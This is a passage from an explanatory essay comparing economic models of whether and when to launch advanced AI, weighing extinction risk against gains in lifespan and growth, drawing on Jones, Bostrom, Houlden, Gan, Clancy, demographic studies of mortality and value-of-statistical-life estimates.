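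The cut-off for halved mortality stays at about 25 percent. If people discount their own futures at 1 percent a year, extending average life from 100 to 200 years increases its discounted length from 50 years to about 67. A 25 percent risk of extinction would bring the expected length back to about 50. The result is therefore not a by-product of population growth, although it could look like one in the original formula.

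The growth-only cut-offs have changed more than the one for halved mortality. The 2023 table gives 4.9 percent for a gamma of 2, but Jones's October 2025 slides give 2 percent or less for a gamma of 2 or 3. The same slides still give 25 percent for halved mortality.

### When everyone dies at once

In both models, the planner treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces the same 10 percent risk either way. Jones names this as a limitation. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower cut-offs.

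If the planner considers extinction twice as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, every cut-off falls by half, from 29.0 percent to 14.5 percent and from 4.9 percent to about 2.4 percent. If extinction is ten times as bad, the cut-offs fall to a tenth. This multiplier matters more than anything in the VSL literature, and it can't be estimated from wage studies.

Growiec and Prettner's argument about children as a hedge would put the multiplier above 1. It also bears on the claim that the two risks are in the same units. That claim holds if a planner counts only years of life, but a parent who cares whether anyone is left afterwards has reason to count the two risks differently.

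### Waiting for a safer AI

The cut-offs also leave out safety research. If the risk is below the cut-off, AI now is better than no AI ever, but AI in five years might be better than both. Jones says that it may be best to delay until safety work can't lower the risk any further, and that his calculations apply only then. In the SIEPR article, he cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

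Houlden adds delay to the first model. Jones's version also overstates the benefit of AI by assuming no economic growth while the AI is off. Houlden instead lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and spreads the extinction risk over the years in which the AI runs.

With a gamma of 1.01, AI growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the correction shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15, which lowers the accumulated risk from 31 to 14 percent. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. The correction matters much less if AI would bring growth of 30 percent.

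Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming that AI brings 30 percent growth. In most cases the pause reduces welfare by about 0.4 percent because it postpones the growth. It helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The gains can then be much larger than the losses, up to 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future.

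The planner can also choose the length of the pause. Houlden assumes the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 13-year pause would reduce it from 1 percent to 0.27 percent. In the original results, not pausing was best in many cases, including those with more curved utility. Houlden corrected these results in August 2025 because the code had returned local optima that were not the best overall. With the new code, some pause is best in cases where the old table had none.

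Houlden's pauses postpone gains in consumption. If AI would also save lives, waiting does more harm, and Jones's second model can be used to estimate how much more. Suppose gamma is 2, the extinction risk is 4 percent, and the planner can adopt AI now or in a year. If AI brings only faster growth, waiting is worthwhile as long as the year's safety work lowers the risk by at least about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the work has to lower it by nearly 0.6 points, because people go on dying at the old rate in the meantime.

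## Counting expected life-years without a price on life

If the case for going ahead with AI rests mostly on longer lives, a model can count years of life and leave out consumption, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but here he takes a person-affecting view, in which only people alive today count. He asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give them the longest expected lives.

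Bostrom starts from the premise that going without superintelligence is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play stays alive.

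### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model offers two choices, an immediate launch or no launch ever. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.) If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's today, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens expected life if

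(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent.

In terms of mortality rates, the cut-off is 1 − m₁/m₀, where m₀ is the yearly probability of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the probability after a successful launch. Jones's formula reduces to the same expression if consumption stays constant and the discount rate is zero. Jones gets about 25 percent because he halves mortality and discounts at 1 percent. Without the discounting his cut-off would be 50 percent, and cutting mortality 35-fold instead of by half raises it to 97 percent. (Bostrom also allows for better quality of life after a launch, which pushes the cut-off higher still.)

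### How long to wait

In practice a developer could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's timing model looks for the delay, *t* years, that maximizes the expected remaining life of people alive today:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second term is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

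Here m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent. The risk that an immediate launch would kill everyone is p₀. Safety research lowers that risk at a continuous rate *k*, which Bostrom writes as *r*. If the research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, k = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The best delay is

t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

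If safety improves by 10 percent a year and the initial risk is 20 percent, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the expression is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.987, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

These delays are very different, but both end in a launch at the same risk, 18.6 percent. Under the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), wherever it started. At 18.6 percent, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four out of five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss cancels out the gain.

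The table applies the formula to other rates of progress. Bostrom publishes the delays, and the second column follows from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
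| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model spotted the mistake.)

Waiting is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly, and it soon becomes unnecessary if research progresses very fast. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and research lowers it slowly. Bostrom emphasizes that most of the delays are short, but the second column seems at least as important, because it shows that launching at the "best" time still carries a large chance of killing everyone unless safety research is very productive.

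The length of life after a launch affects the delay mainly when the gain is modest. If a successful launch gave people 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the 8-month delay would grow to almost 11 years. In the case with a 9.4-year delay, abolishing death would shorten the delay only to 9.1 years.

The best delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. With an initial risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the formula gives about 4 months for someone with 10 years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom notes this conflict between old and young, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, many of whom are old or sick, would favor an earlier launch.

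### Pausing just before the launch

In Bostrom's more complicated versions of the model, discounting future years usually lengthens the delay, giving less weight to each additional year of life lengthens it somewhat, and better quality of life after the launch shortens it.

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, until the easy problems run out. In this version, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it comes after the system is ready but before its release. If the planner can also control the speed of development, the best policy is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means going faster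 at first so that the productive period starts sooner, then pausing before release.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

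Bostrom warns that a real pause might move development to less careful countries, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The economist Li Gan extends Bostrom's timing condition in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a formal paper from November 2026. Bostrom assumes that the planner knows how fast research lowers the risk, but Gan's regulator must set the rules without knowing this. The regulator wants to guarantee limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how far development falls behind schedule. It can guarantee both only if the productivity of safety research meets a certain minimum, and nobody has measured that productivity.

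In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The alternative is to put all computing power into safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. Even if research is barely productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

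Gan also includes the risk that AI systems already in use will cause a catastrophe during a pause, a risk that Bostrom's timing models leave out of the main calculation. But Gan measures the cost of waiting in lost services, reports it separately from the risk, and puts no value on the deaths that a faster launch might prevent. The paper therefore can't show whether Bostrom's delays are too long or too short, but it does show how much its results depend on the productivity of safety research.

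### What the model gains and loses without money

Counting expected life-years without pricing them avoids extrapolating the VSL to risks of 20 or 50 percent, or using it to infer Jones's constant ū.

This simple model leaves out consumption. If AI made everyone rich but no healthier, m₁ would equal m₀ and the cut-off would be zero, compared with 4.9 percent in Jones's model. An analyst could include income through the quality weights, but would then need a way to compare income with years of life, which is the problem the VSL was meant to solve. The model also can't be used to work out how much money to spend on safety, because the only thing given up for safety in it is time.

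Dropping the value of a statistical life (VSL) also discards evidence about how people feel about risking their lives. Counting expected years implies that a person should be indifferent to taking a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept this bet, even with an extra $10,000 or an extra year of life for winning.

This count of expected life-years leaves out future generations, which can reverse the conclusion about delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count too and the delays make humanity's survival more likely.

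Bostrom's model also gives no value to the survival of humanity as such. He says in a footnote that the risk in the model can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill, so the model, like Jones's, treats extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

### Killing most people to extend a few lives

A reader objected to that footnote in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the simple model would favor launching. The reader thinks most people would find this bargain horrible, and finds a 97 percent chance of killing everyone even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on.

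Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models include more considerations. He adds that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technological progress, even if the numbers match. The certain bargain would also produce extreme inequality between those who die and those who live for centuries.

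The reader replies that the problem remains at lower risks. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety improves by 5 percent a year, the timing model favors launching at a risk of 32 percent. By the same reasoning, it would favor killing 32 percent of people to give the others very long lives.

Bostrom is right that killing people is morally different from risking their lives, and that inequality matters. But a sum of life-years reflects neither, so his reply supports the reader's main point that a rise in life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

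### Caring about more than one's own years

Jan Kulveit objects in the same discussion that ordinary people want things the model leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also expects people to quote the paper as support for faster AI development, despite its disclaimers.

Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. In the paper he argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. This argument covers relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address people's concern about whether humanity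 continues.

Another commenter, habryka, argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom responds that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but habryka points out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

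A small concern for the future changes the results a great deal. The reader who raised the 97 percent objection reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. By then, the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

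The delay can grow this much because the exact launch date makes little difference to life expectancy. In this case, launching immediately gives an expected 1,120 years, and waiting the optimal 8 months adds less than a year. People who want to protect future generations can therefore wait much longer and lose only a modest amount of their own life expectancy, as long as they accept the model's assumption of very long lives.

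In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Häggström also calls Bostrom's statement that he is adopting only one perspective a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will take as advice.

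In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom says that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still work out the risks and benefits to inform it. This is a reasonable defense of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand, because a launch would affect everyone, including the people who refused.

Several commenters add that some outcomes would be worse than death. The model gives a failed launch a value of zero, so it cannot represent a future in which AI keeps large numbers of people in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would lower the cut-offs.

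### Longer lives without superintelligence

The comparison of 40 years with 1,400 also assumes that medicine makes little progress without superintelligence. One commenter complains that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years.

Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to delay the AI launch by 50 years. He also runs a version of the model in which mortality falls to its post-launch level before the launch. The best pauses get longer, though not dramatically at a 3 percent discount rate. He doesn't say how likely either scenario is.

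In the discussion, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people at very low temperatures for later revival (cryonics), would justify waiting longer. He thinks longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far and that social obstacles make widespread use of cryonics unlikely. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which he takes as another reason to pause late instead of early. He offers no probabilities.

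The complaint is strong because even a moderate medical advance would change the best delay. If ordinary medicine raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the now-or-never cut-off would fall only from 97.1 to 94.3 percent. But with an initial risk of 20 percent and safety improving by 10 percent a year, the best delay would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years.

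## How much longer the models assume people will live

The assumed gain in lifespan affects these cut-offs more than almost any other number, and it varies widely between models. Jones assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Bostrom assumes that it raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, or to 60 in a more cautious case. Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a lifespan of 150 years. None of these numbers is a forecast fitted to data.

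Jones calls the doubling a large change and supports it only with a general argument. Jones reasons that researchers already use AI to study proteins, discover drugs and read medical images, so an AI that could raise economic growth to 10 percent would surely improve medicine too.

Bostrom starts from the actual death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year. Someone who faced a 0.07 percent risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average (2,000 at 0.05 percent and 1,250 at 0.08 percent). Bostrom assumes that medicine could bring everyone's risk to this level and keep it there. He considers this conservative, because accidents and other external causes account for most deaths at that age and superintelligence might prevent many of them. His cautious case adds a round 20 years, for a world in which aging remains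 untreated.

Amodei's figure extends the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75. Another doubling would bring people to 150. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) guesses that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. But he writes that his list of medical predictions is "not based on any rigorous methodology". At Davos in January 2025, he called a doubling of human lifespans "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

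The trend could just as well be read as a gain of 35 years per century, which would have people living to 110. It is also a poor guide to the future, because much of the twentieth-century gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and that gain can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges that slowing aging is a different task from preventing early deaths, but trusts that science would find a way to continue the trend.

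### What a constant death rate hides

Jones and Bostrom both assume that the risk of dying is the same every year, whatever a person's age. This simplifies the formulas, since life expectancy is then one divided by the death rate, but it also means a 90-year-old is no more likely to die this year than a 20-year-old. At Jones's starting rate of 1 percent, both can expect another 100 years. Even without AI, 37 percent of people would live past 100 and 14 percent past 200.

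Using a single death rate for all ages can give a misleading life expectancy. About 7.5 of every 1,000 people worldwide died in 2019, according to figures that the economist Matt Clancy (2023) uses in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. If people died at that rate at every age, life expectancy would be 133 years. Actual life expectancy was 72.8 years, and the death rate was low because so much of the world's population is young.

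In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that death rates rise exponentially over much of adult life, a result whose history Kirkwood (2015) reviews in *Deciphering death*. The Gompertz formula is

m(age) = α × e^(β × age)

where α sets the overall level of mortality and β sets how steeply it climbs. For US men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates α at 0.000058 and β at 0.085. The time it takes the death rate to double is ln(2)/β, or about 8 years. The pattern is very regular in middle and later life. *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* finds that the formula fits well after age 35 in every state. It is less certain at the oldest ages. Recorded death rates climb more slowly after 80, though, as the title of *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* suggests, part of that slowdown may come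 from bad records.

Halving a death rate that doubles with every eight years of age gives each person the death rate of someone eight years younger. A 60-year-old would face the risk that a 52-year-old faces now. People would therefore live about eight years longer, or seven if the rate doubles every seven years. On the curve for US men, life expectancy at birth rises from 79 to 87. Adding 100 years this way would require dividing death rates at every age by about 5,000.

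This changes Jones's result drastically. If life expectancy goes from 100 to 107 years, the death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.935 percent. With a gamma of 2 and growth of 10 percent, welfare with AI is

7 / (1% + 0.935%) − 1 / (1% + 0.935% + 10%) = 353.5

Welfare without AI is still 325, so the cut-off risk is 1 − 325/353.5, or 8.1 percent, compared with 29.0 percent when life expectancy doubles. The seven extra years alone would justify a risk of only 3.4 percent, so longer life now matters less than faster growth, which alone justifies 4.9 percent.

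The 8 percent figure probably understates what the extra years are worth to people alive today, because it adds them to a 100-year life. A 40-year-old on the curve for US men has 40 years left, and halving mortality raises this to 47.7. If the only aim is to maximize that person's expected years, the cut-off is 1 − 40/47.7, or 16 percent. Discounting later years at 1 percent lowers it to 13 percent. That is about half the 25 percent that Jones's constant death rate gives for halved mortality alone.

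People would live very long lives only if the death rate rose less steeply with age. The table shows the expected years of life for the same 40-year-old under several changes to the death rate. Like Bostrom's simplest model, it does not discount future years.

| Effect of AI on death rates | Expected years left at age 40 | Cut-off risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | – |
| Half of today's rate at every age | 48 | 16% |
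| A tenth of today's rate at every age | 66 | 40% |
| Rate climbs half as fast after 40 | 65 | 39% |
| Rate stops climbing at 40 | 575 | 93% |
| Rate returns to a healthy 20-year-old's and stays there | 1,400 | 97% |

Cutting the death rate by 90 percent at every age would add only 26 years of life, while keeping the death rate from rising with age would add more than 500. Bostrom's cut-off of 97 percent therefore assumes that AI would both stop and reverse aging. An analyst who expects AI to cure diseases but not affect aging should use something much closer to his 20-year case, which gives a cut-off of 33 percent.

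### Curing diseases one at a time

To estimate how much a cure would raise life expectancy, demographers can remove one cause of death from a life table and recalculate. The US government did this for 33 causes in *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013). At the death rates of those years, a newborn had a 31 percent chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22 percent chance of dying of cancer. Yet according to the tables, eliminating heart disease would have raised life expectancy by almost 4 years.

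The gain is small because most people who die of heart disease are old, and many of them would die of something else fairly soon. The Gompertz formula gives nearly the same answer. If heart disease accounts for 31 percent of deaths at every age, removing it has the same effect as making everyone ln(1/0.69)/0.085 = 4.4 years younger.

Estimates vary with the diseases common in each country. In China, *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* finds that eliminating cardiovascular disease, a broader category that includes strokes, would add 8.13 years to life expectancy. Eliminating cancer would add 2.68 years, respiratory disease 0.88 and diabetes 0.24. These gains add up to about 12 years, but removing all four diseases at once would add somewhat more, because people saved from one could no longer die of the other three.

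Prevention has similar limits. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* estimates that removing every risk factor in its model, from smoking to high blood pressure, would add 6.26 years for men and 5.05 for women. Smoking is the largest single factor for men, at 2.45 years.

Amodei thinks AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent or more. Based on the Chinese figures, that would add about two and a half of the 75 extra years of life he hopes for. Curing heart disease and most other illnesses would add perhaps another ten. Nearly all the rest would have to come from slowing aging, the part of his forecast with the least evidence.

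### The slowdown in life expectancy

Recent studies also cast doubt on the trend Amodei extends. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied 23 rich countries. They grouped people by year of birth, so each figure is the average lifespan of a real generation. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

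The three demographers used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000, and all six showed slower gains. In the leading countries, life expectancy is forecast to rise by 0.22 to 0.29 years with each birth year, 37 to 52 percent less than before. No generation in the study is forecast to live to 100 on average.

Such forecasts have sometimes been too pessimistic. When the researchers tested their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are already known, one method underestimated lifespans by 2.4 years on average. That error is still smaller than the 3 years by which the same method's forecasts for the next generations fall below the old trend. More than half of the slowdown also comes from slower gains in survival among children under five, whose deaths are already recorded. So few young children now die in these countries that their survival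 can improve little further.

As a check, they doubled the forecast pace at which death rates fall, using Switzerland as an example. The average gain in life expectancy rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the early twentieth century. An AI that only doubled the speed of medical progress would not bring back that earlier pace.

The evidence from Western Europe is more hopeful. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 regions with about 400 million people. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days a year. But the regions with the longest lives kept improving at nearly their earlier pace, and much of the slowdown elsewhere was associated with deaths between the ages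 of 55 and 74. This suggests that life expectancy slowed because many regions fell behind the leading ones, rather than because Europeans reached a biological limit.

*Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* also found that life expectancy rose more slowly after 2011 in every country studied except Norway, as progress against heart disease and cancer slowed, though it kept rising in several other northern countries.

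S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher in Chicago, draws the most pessimistic conclusion. According to the abstract of his 2024 paper, no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100, and radical life extension is implausible in this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". William Mair, a biologist interviewed for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), notes that average lifespans rose over the period Olshansky studied while the maximum stayed the same.

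Optimists are counting on the exception in Olshansky's conclusion. The advocacy site Fight Aging! replies in *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* that past medicine treated the diseases of old age, whereas new therapies target aging itself. It concedes that these therapies have not yet reached patients widely. Past trends can't rule out a new kind of treatment, but they give no reason to expect one.

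A slowdown affects the case for AI in two opposite ways. It undermines forecasts that extend the twentieth-century trend. But it also means that people will gain less without AI, so a given lifespan with AI is a bigger improvement. (Jones, like Bostrom, leaves medical progress without AI out of his main calculation, which overstates AI's contribution.)

The next table puts several of these gains into Jones's formula, with a gamma of 2, AI growth of 10 percent and a life expectancy of 100 years without AI.

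| Life expectancy with AI | Reason for the figure | Cut-off risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | AI raises incomes only | 4.9% |
| 107 | Halved death rates on a Gompertz curve | 8.1% |
| 112 | No deaths from the four diseases in the Chinese study | 10.1% |
| 125 | A century of gains at the pace Andrade and colleagues forecast | 14.6% |
| 200 | Jones's assumption | 29.0% |
| 1,400 | Bostrom's assumption | 49.6% |

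The 125-year row takes Amodei's compression of a century of progress literally, but uses a pace of about 0.25 years of life per year, which Andrade and colleagues do not themselves project so far ahead. It gives half of Jones's cut-off. (Bostrom's 1,400 years produce a far lower cut-off here than in his own model, mostly because Jones discounts the future.)

### How much AI could speed up medicine

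Amodei bases his case for a sudden acceleration on both the trend and how discoveries are made. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, and often years later than they could have. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. To Amodei, this suggests that biology is short of talent more than of money or luck, and so millions of copies of a brilliant AI researcher could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

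He is very skeptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and biological data are often too messy to show what causes what. Studies in people also take years, or decades if the outcome is long-term survival.

Clinical trials are the most familiar bottleneck, and Amodei attributes much of their slowness to weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so researchers need large trials to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Highly effective treatments move faster. For example, regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines in nine months. If AI produces drugs that work very well, he thinks a year of trials per drug may be enough.

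This is plausible for many diseases, but much less so for aging. A vaccine trial can count infections within months. A trial of a drug that slows aging has to wait for people to grow old, unless researchers find a measurement that reliably predicts how long a person will live. Amodei names such a measurement as perhaps the most important missing piece. He also admits in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not know it yet. A government deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction would therefore have to decide before anyone could confirm the main benefit. (Treatments would also take time to reach poorer countries, which lowers the gain further.)

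Nobody knows whether AI would stop aging, so a careful analyst would average over the possibilities, and the result depends heavily on how the averaging is done. Suppose AI is certain to halve death rates at every age and also has a 1 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years. If the analyst simply counts expected years, that small chance raises the cut-off for a 40-year-old from 16 to 35 percent. In Jones's formula, which discounts the future at 1 percent, it raises the cut-off only from 8.1 to 8.8 percent. Results from undiscounted models can therefore depend largely on an outcome the analyst considers very unlikely.

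### Health gains from ordinary science

Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, models health gains much more carefully than Jones or Bostrom does. He asks a different question, whether faster science is worthwhile if it lets small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. The danger in his model comes from these viruses rather than from AI itself, but the trade-off has the same form, with longer lives and higher incomes weighed against mass death.

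Clancy uses the historical rise in world life expectancy, which was 0.338 years per year for several decades. As a starting assumption, he credits half of this gain directly to science and half to economic growth. Science also causes part of that growth, which brings its total share to about 56 percent. A year of science therefore adds about 0.19 years, or ten weeks, to the average life. He assumes the benefit takes 74 years to arrive.

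Clancy's rate offers a rough check on Amodei. At that rate, 50 to 100 years of science would add between 10 and 19 years of life, and Jones's formula would then give cut-offs of about 9 to 13 percent.

In Clancy's simplest model, each year of science permanently raises population growth by lowering death rates. He compares spending on science with giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He finds that a dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good if there is no new biological danger, and health accounts for 175 of the 331. Clancy distrusts this result, partly because much of the benefit comes from people who would not otherwise be born.

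He therefore builds a second version using US Social Security data on survival at each age, with forecasts for people born as late as 2100. In this version, medical progress slows over time and lifespans approach a ceiling of 120 years. The number of births stays fixed, so science helps only by preventing early deaths. If science stops for 12 months, health progress eventually falls about 7 months behind.

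The benefit of science drops from 331 to 69, and the part due to health drops from 175 to 25. Health goes from being worth two and a half times as much as income to about two-thirds as much. Faster science is worthwhile if the new viruses kill less than 0.155 percent of people a year in the first version, and less than 0.132 percent in the second. These limits are close because the second version also shrinks the benefit of a pause. Delaying the danger by a year helps only the people alive at the time in the second version, whereas in the first it leaves the population permanently larger.

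The health assumptions matter much more once extinction is possible. Clancy takes estimates from a forecasting tournament in which biosecurity experts put the added risk of extinction from engineered viruses at about 0.02 percent a year. He then calculates how valuable humanity's long-term future must be for a pause in science to be worthwhile, measured in years of the present world population's wellbeing. The threshold is 472 years with the simple health model and 95 with the realistic one. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions, estimated a risk more than a hundred times lower, which raises the thresholds to about 91,000 and 19,000 years.

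Replacing constant health gains with shrinking ones thus makes the threshold for a pause about five times easier to meet, whichever group is right about the risk. The disagreement between the two groups moves the threshold far more, by a factor of about 200. Clancy's figures also can't settle how much AI would improve health, because he assumes a 1.6 percent chance each year that AI transforms the world and stops using historical trends to measure the benefits of science once it does.

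## Counting lives or counting life-years

Americans are almost ten times as likely to die in a given year at 60 as at 30 (Aldy and Viscusi, *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, 2007), so better medicine mostly saves old people. Extinction would kill everyone, including every child. If a model counts deaths, saving one 85-year-old makes up for losing one 5-year-old. If it counts years of life, saving the 85-year-old makes up for only a small part of that loss, so the medical benefits of AI shrink relative to the risk.

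### From a price per life to a price per year

Jones's $250,000 per year of life is simply $10 million divided by 40 years. Most economists, like HHS, discount the years first, using the formula

value of a life-year = r × VSL / [1 − (1 + r)^−L]

where L is the number of years left and r is the discount rate. At 3 percent, 40 years count as only 23.1, so each is worth about $433,000.

The $433,000 is the value of a year lived now. A year lived 40 years from now is worth only $133,000 today, so an analyst who uses $433,000 has to discount future years. Multiplying $433,000 by 40 undiscounted years would value the life at $17.3 million instead of $10 million.

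Discounting also reduces the difference in value between old and young lives. A 60-year-old American can expect about 23 more years, which are worth $5.75 million at $250,000 a year but $7.1 million at $433,000 per discounted year. Jones also assumes an equal value per year in the 2025 spending paper, so a life worth $10 million with 40 years left is worth $7.5 million with 30 years left. Discounting at 3 percent would raise the $7.5 million to $8.5 million.

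A few economists have estimated the value of a life-year from wages or car purchases instead of dividing up a VSL. Aldy and Viscusi list five such studies, whose results range from $269,000 to $2.3 million in 2000 dollars. Aldy and Viscusi consider about $300,000 the most plausible labor-market estimate.

### Whether every year is worth the same

A constant value per year implies that the VSL is highest at birth and then falls. Economic models can produce this pattern if people can borrow freely against future earnings and insure against outliving their savings, because they then consume the same amount every year. Real people are more limited in how much they can borrow and insure. A 20-year-old with good prospects but little cash, for example, can't pay much for safety. In models that include such limits, the VSL usually rises in early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then falls.

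Aldy and Viscusi's *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008) finds the same pattern in US wages from 1993 to 2000. Most earlier studies gave all workers in an industry the same risk of death, although older workers are more likely to die on the job in every industry except mining. Aldy and Viscusi used separate death rates for each age group. In 2000 the VSL was $3.7 million for workers aged 18 to 24, $9.7 million at 35 to 44, and $3.4 million at 55 to 62.

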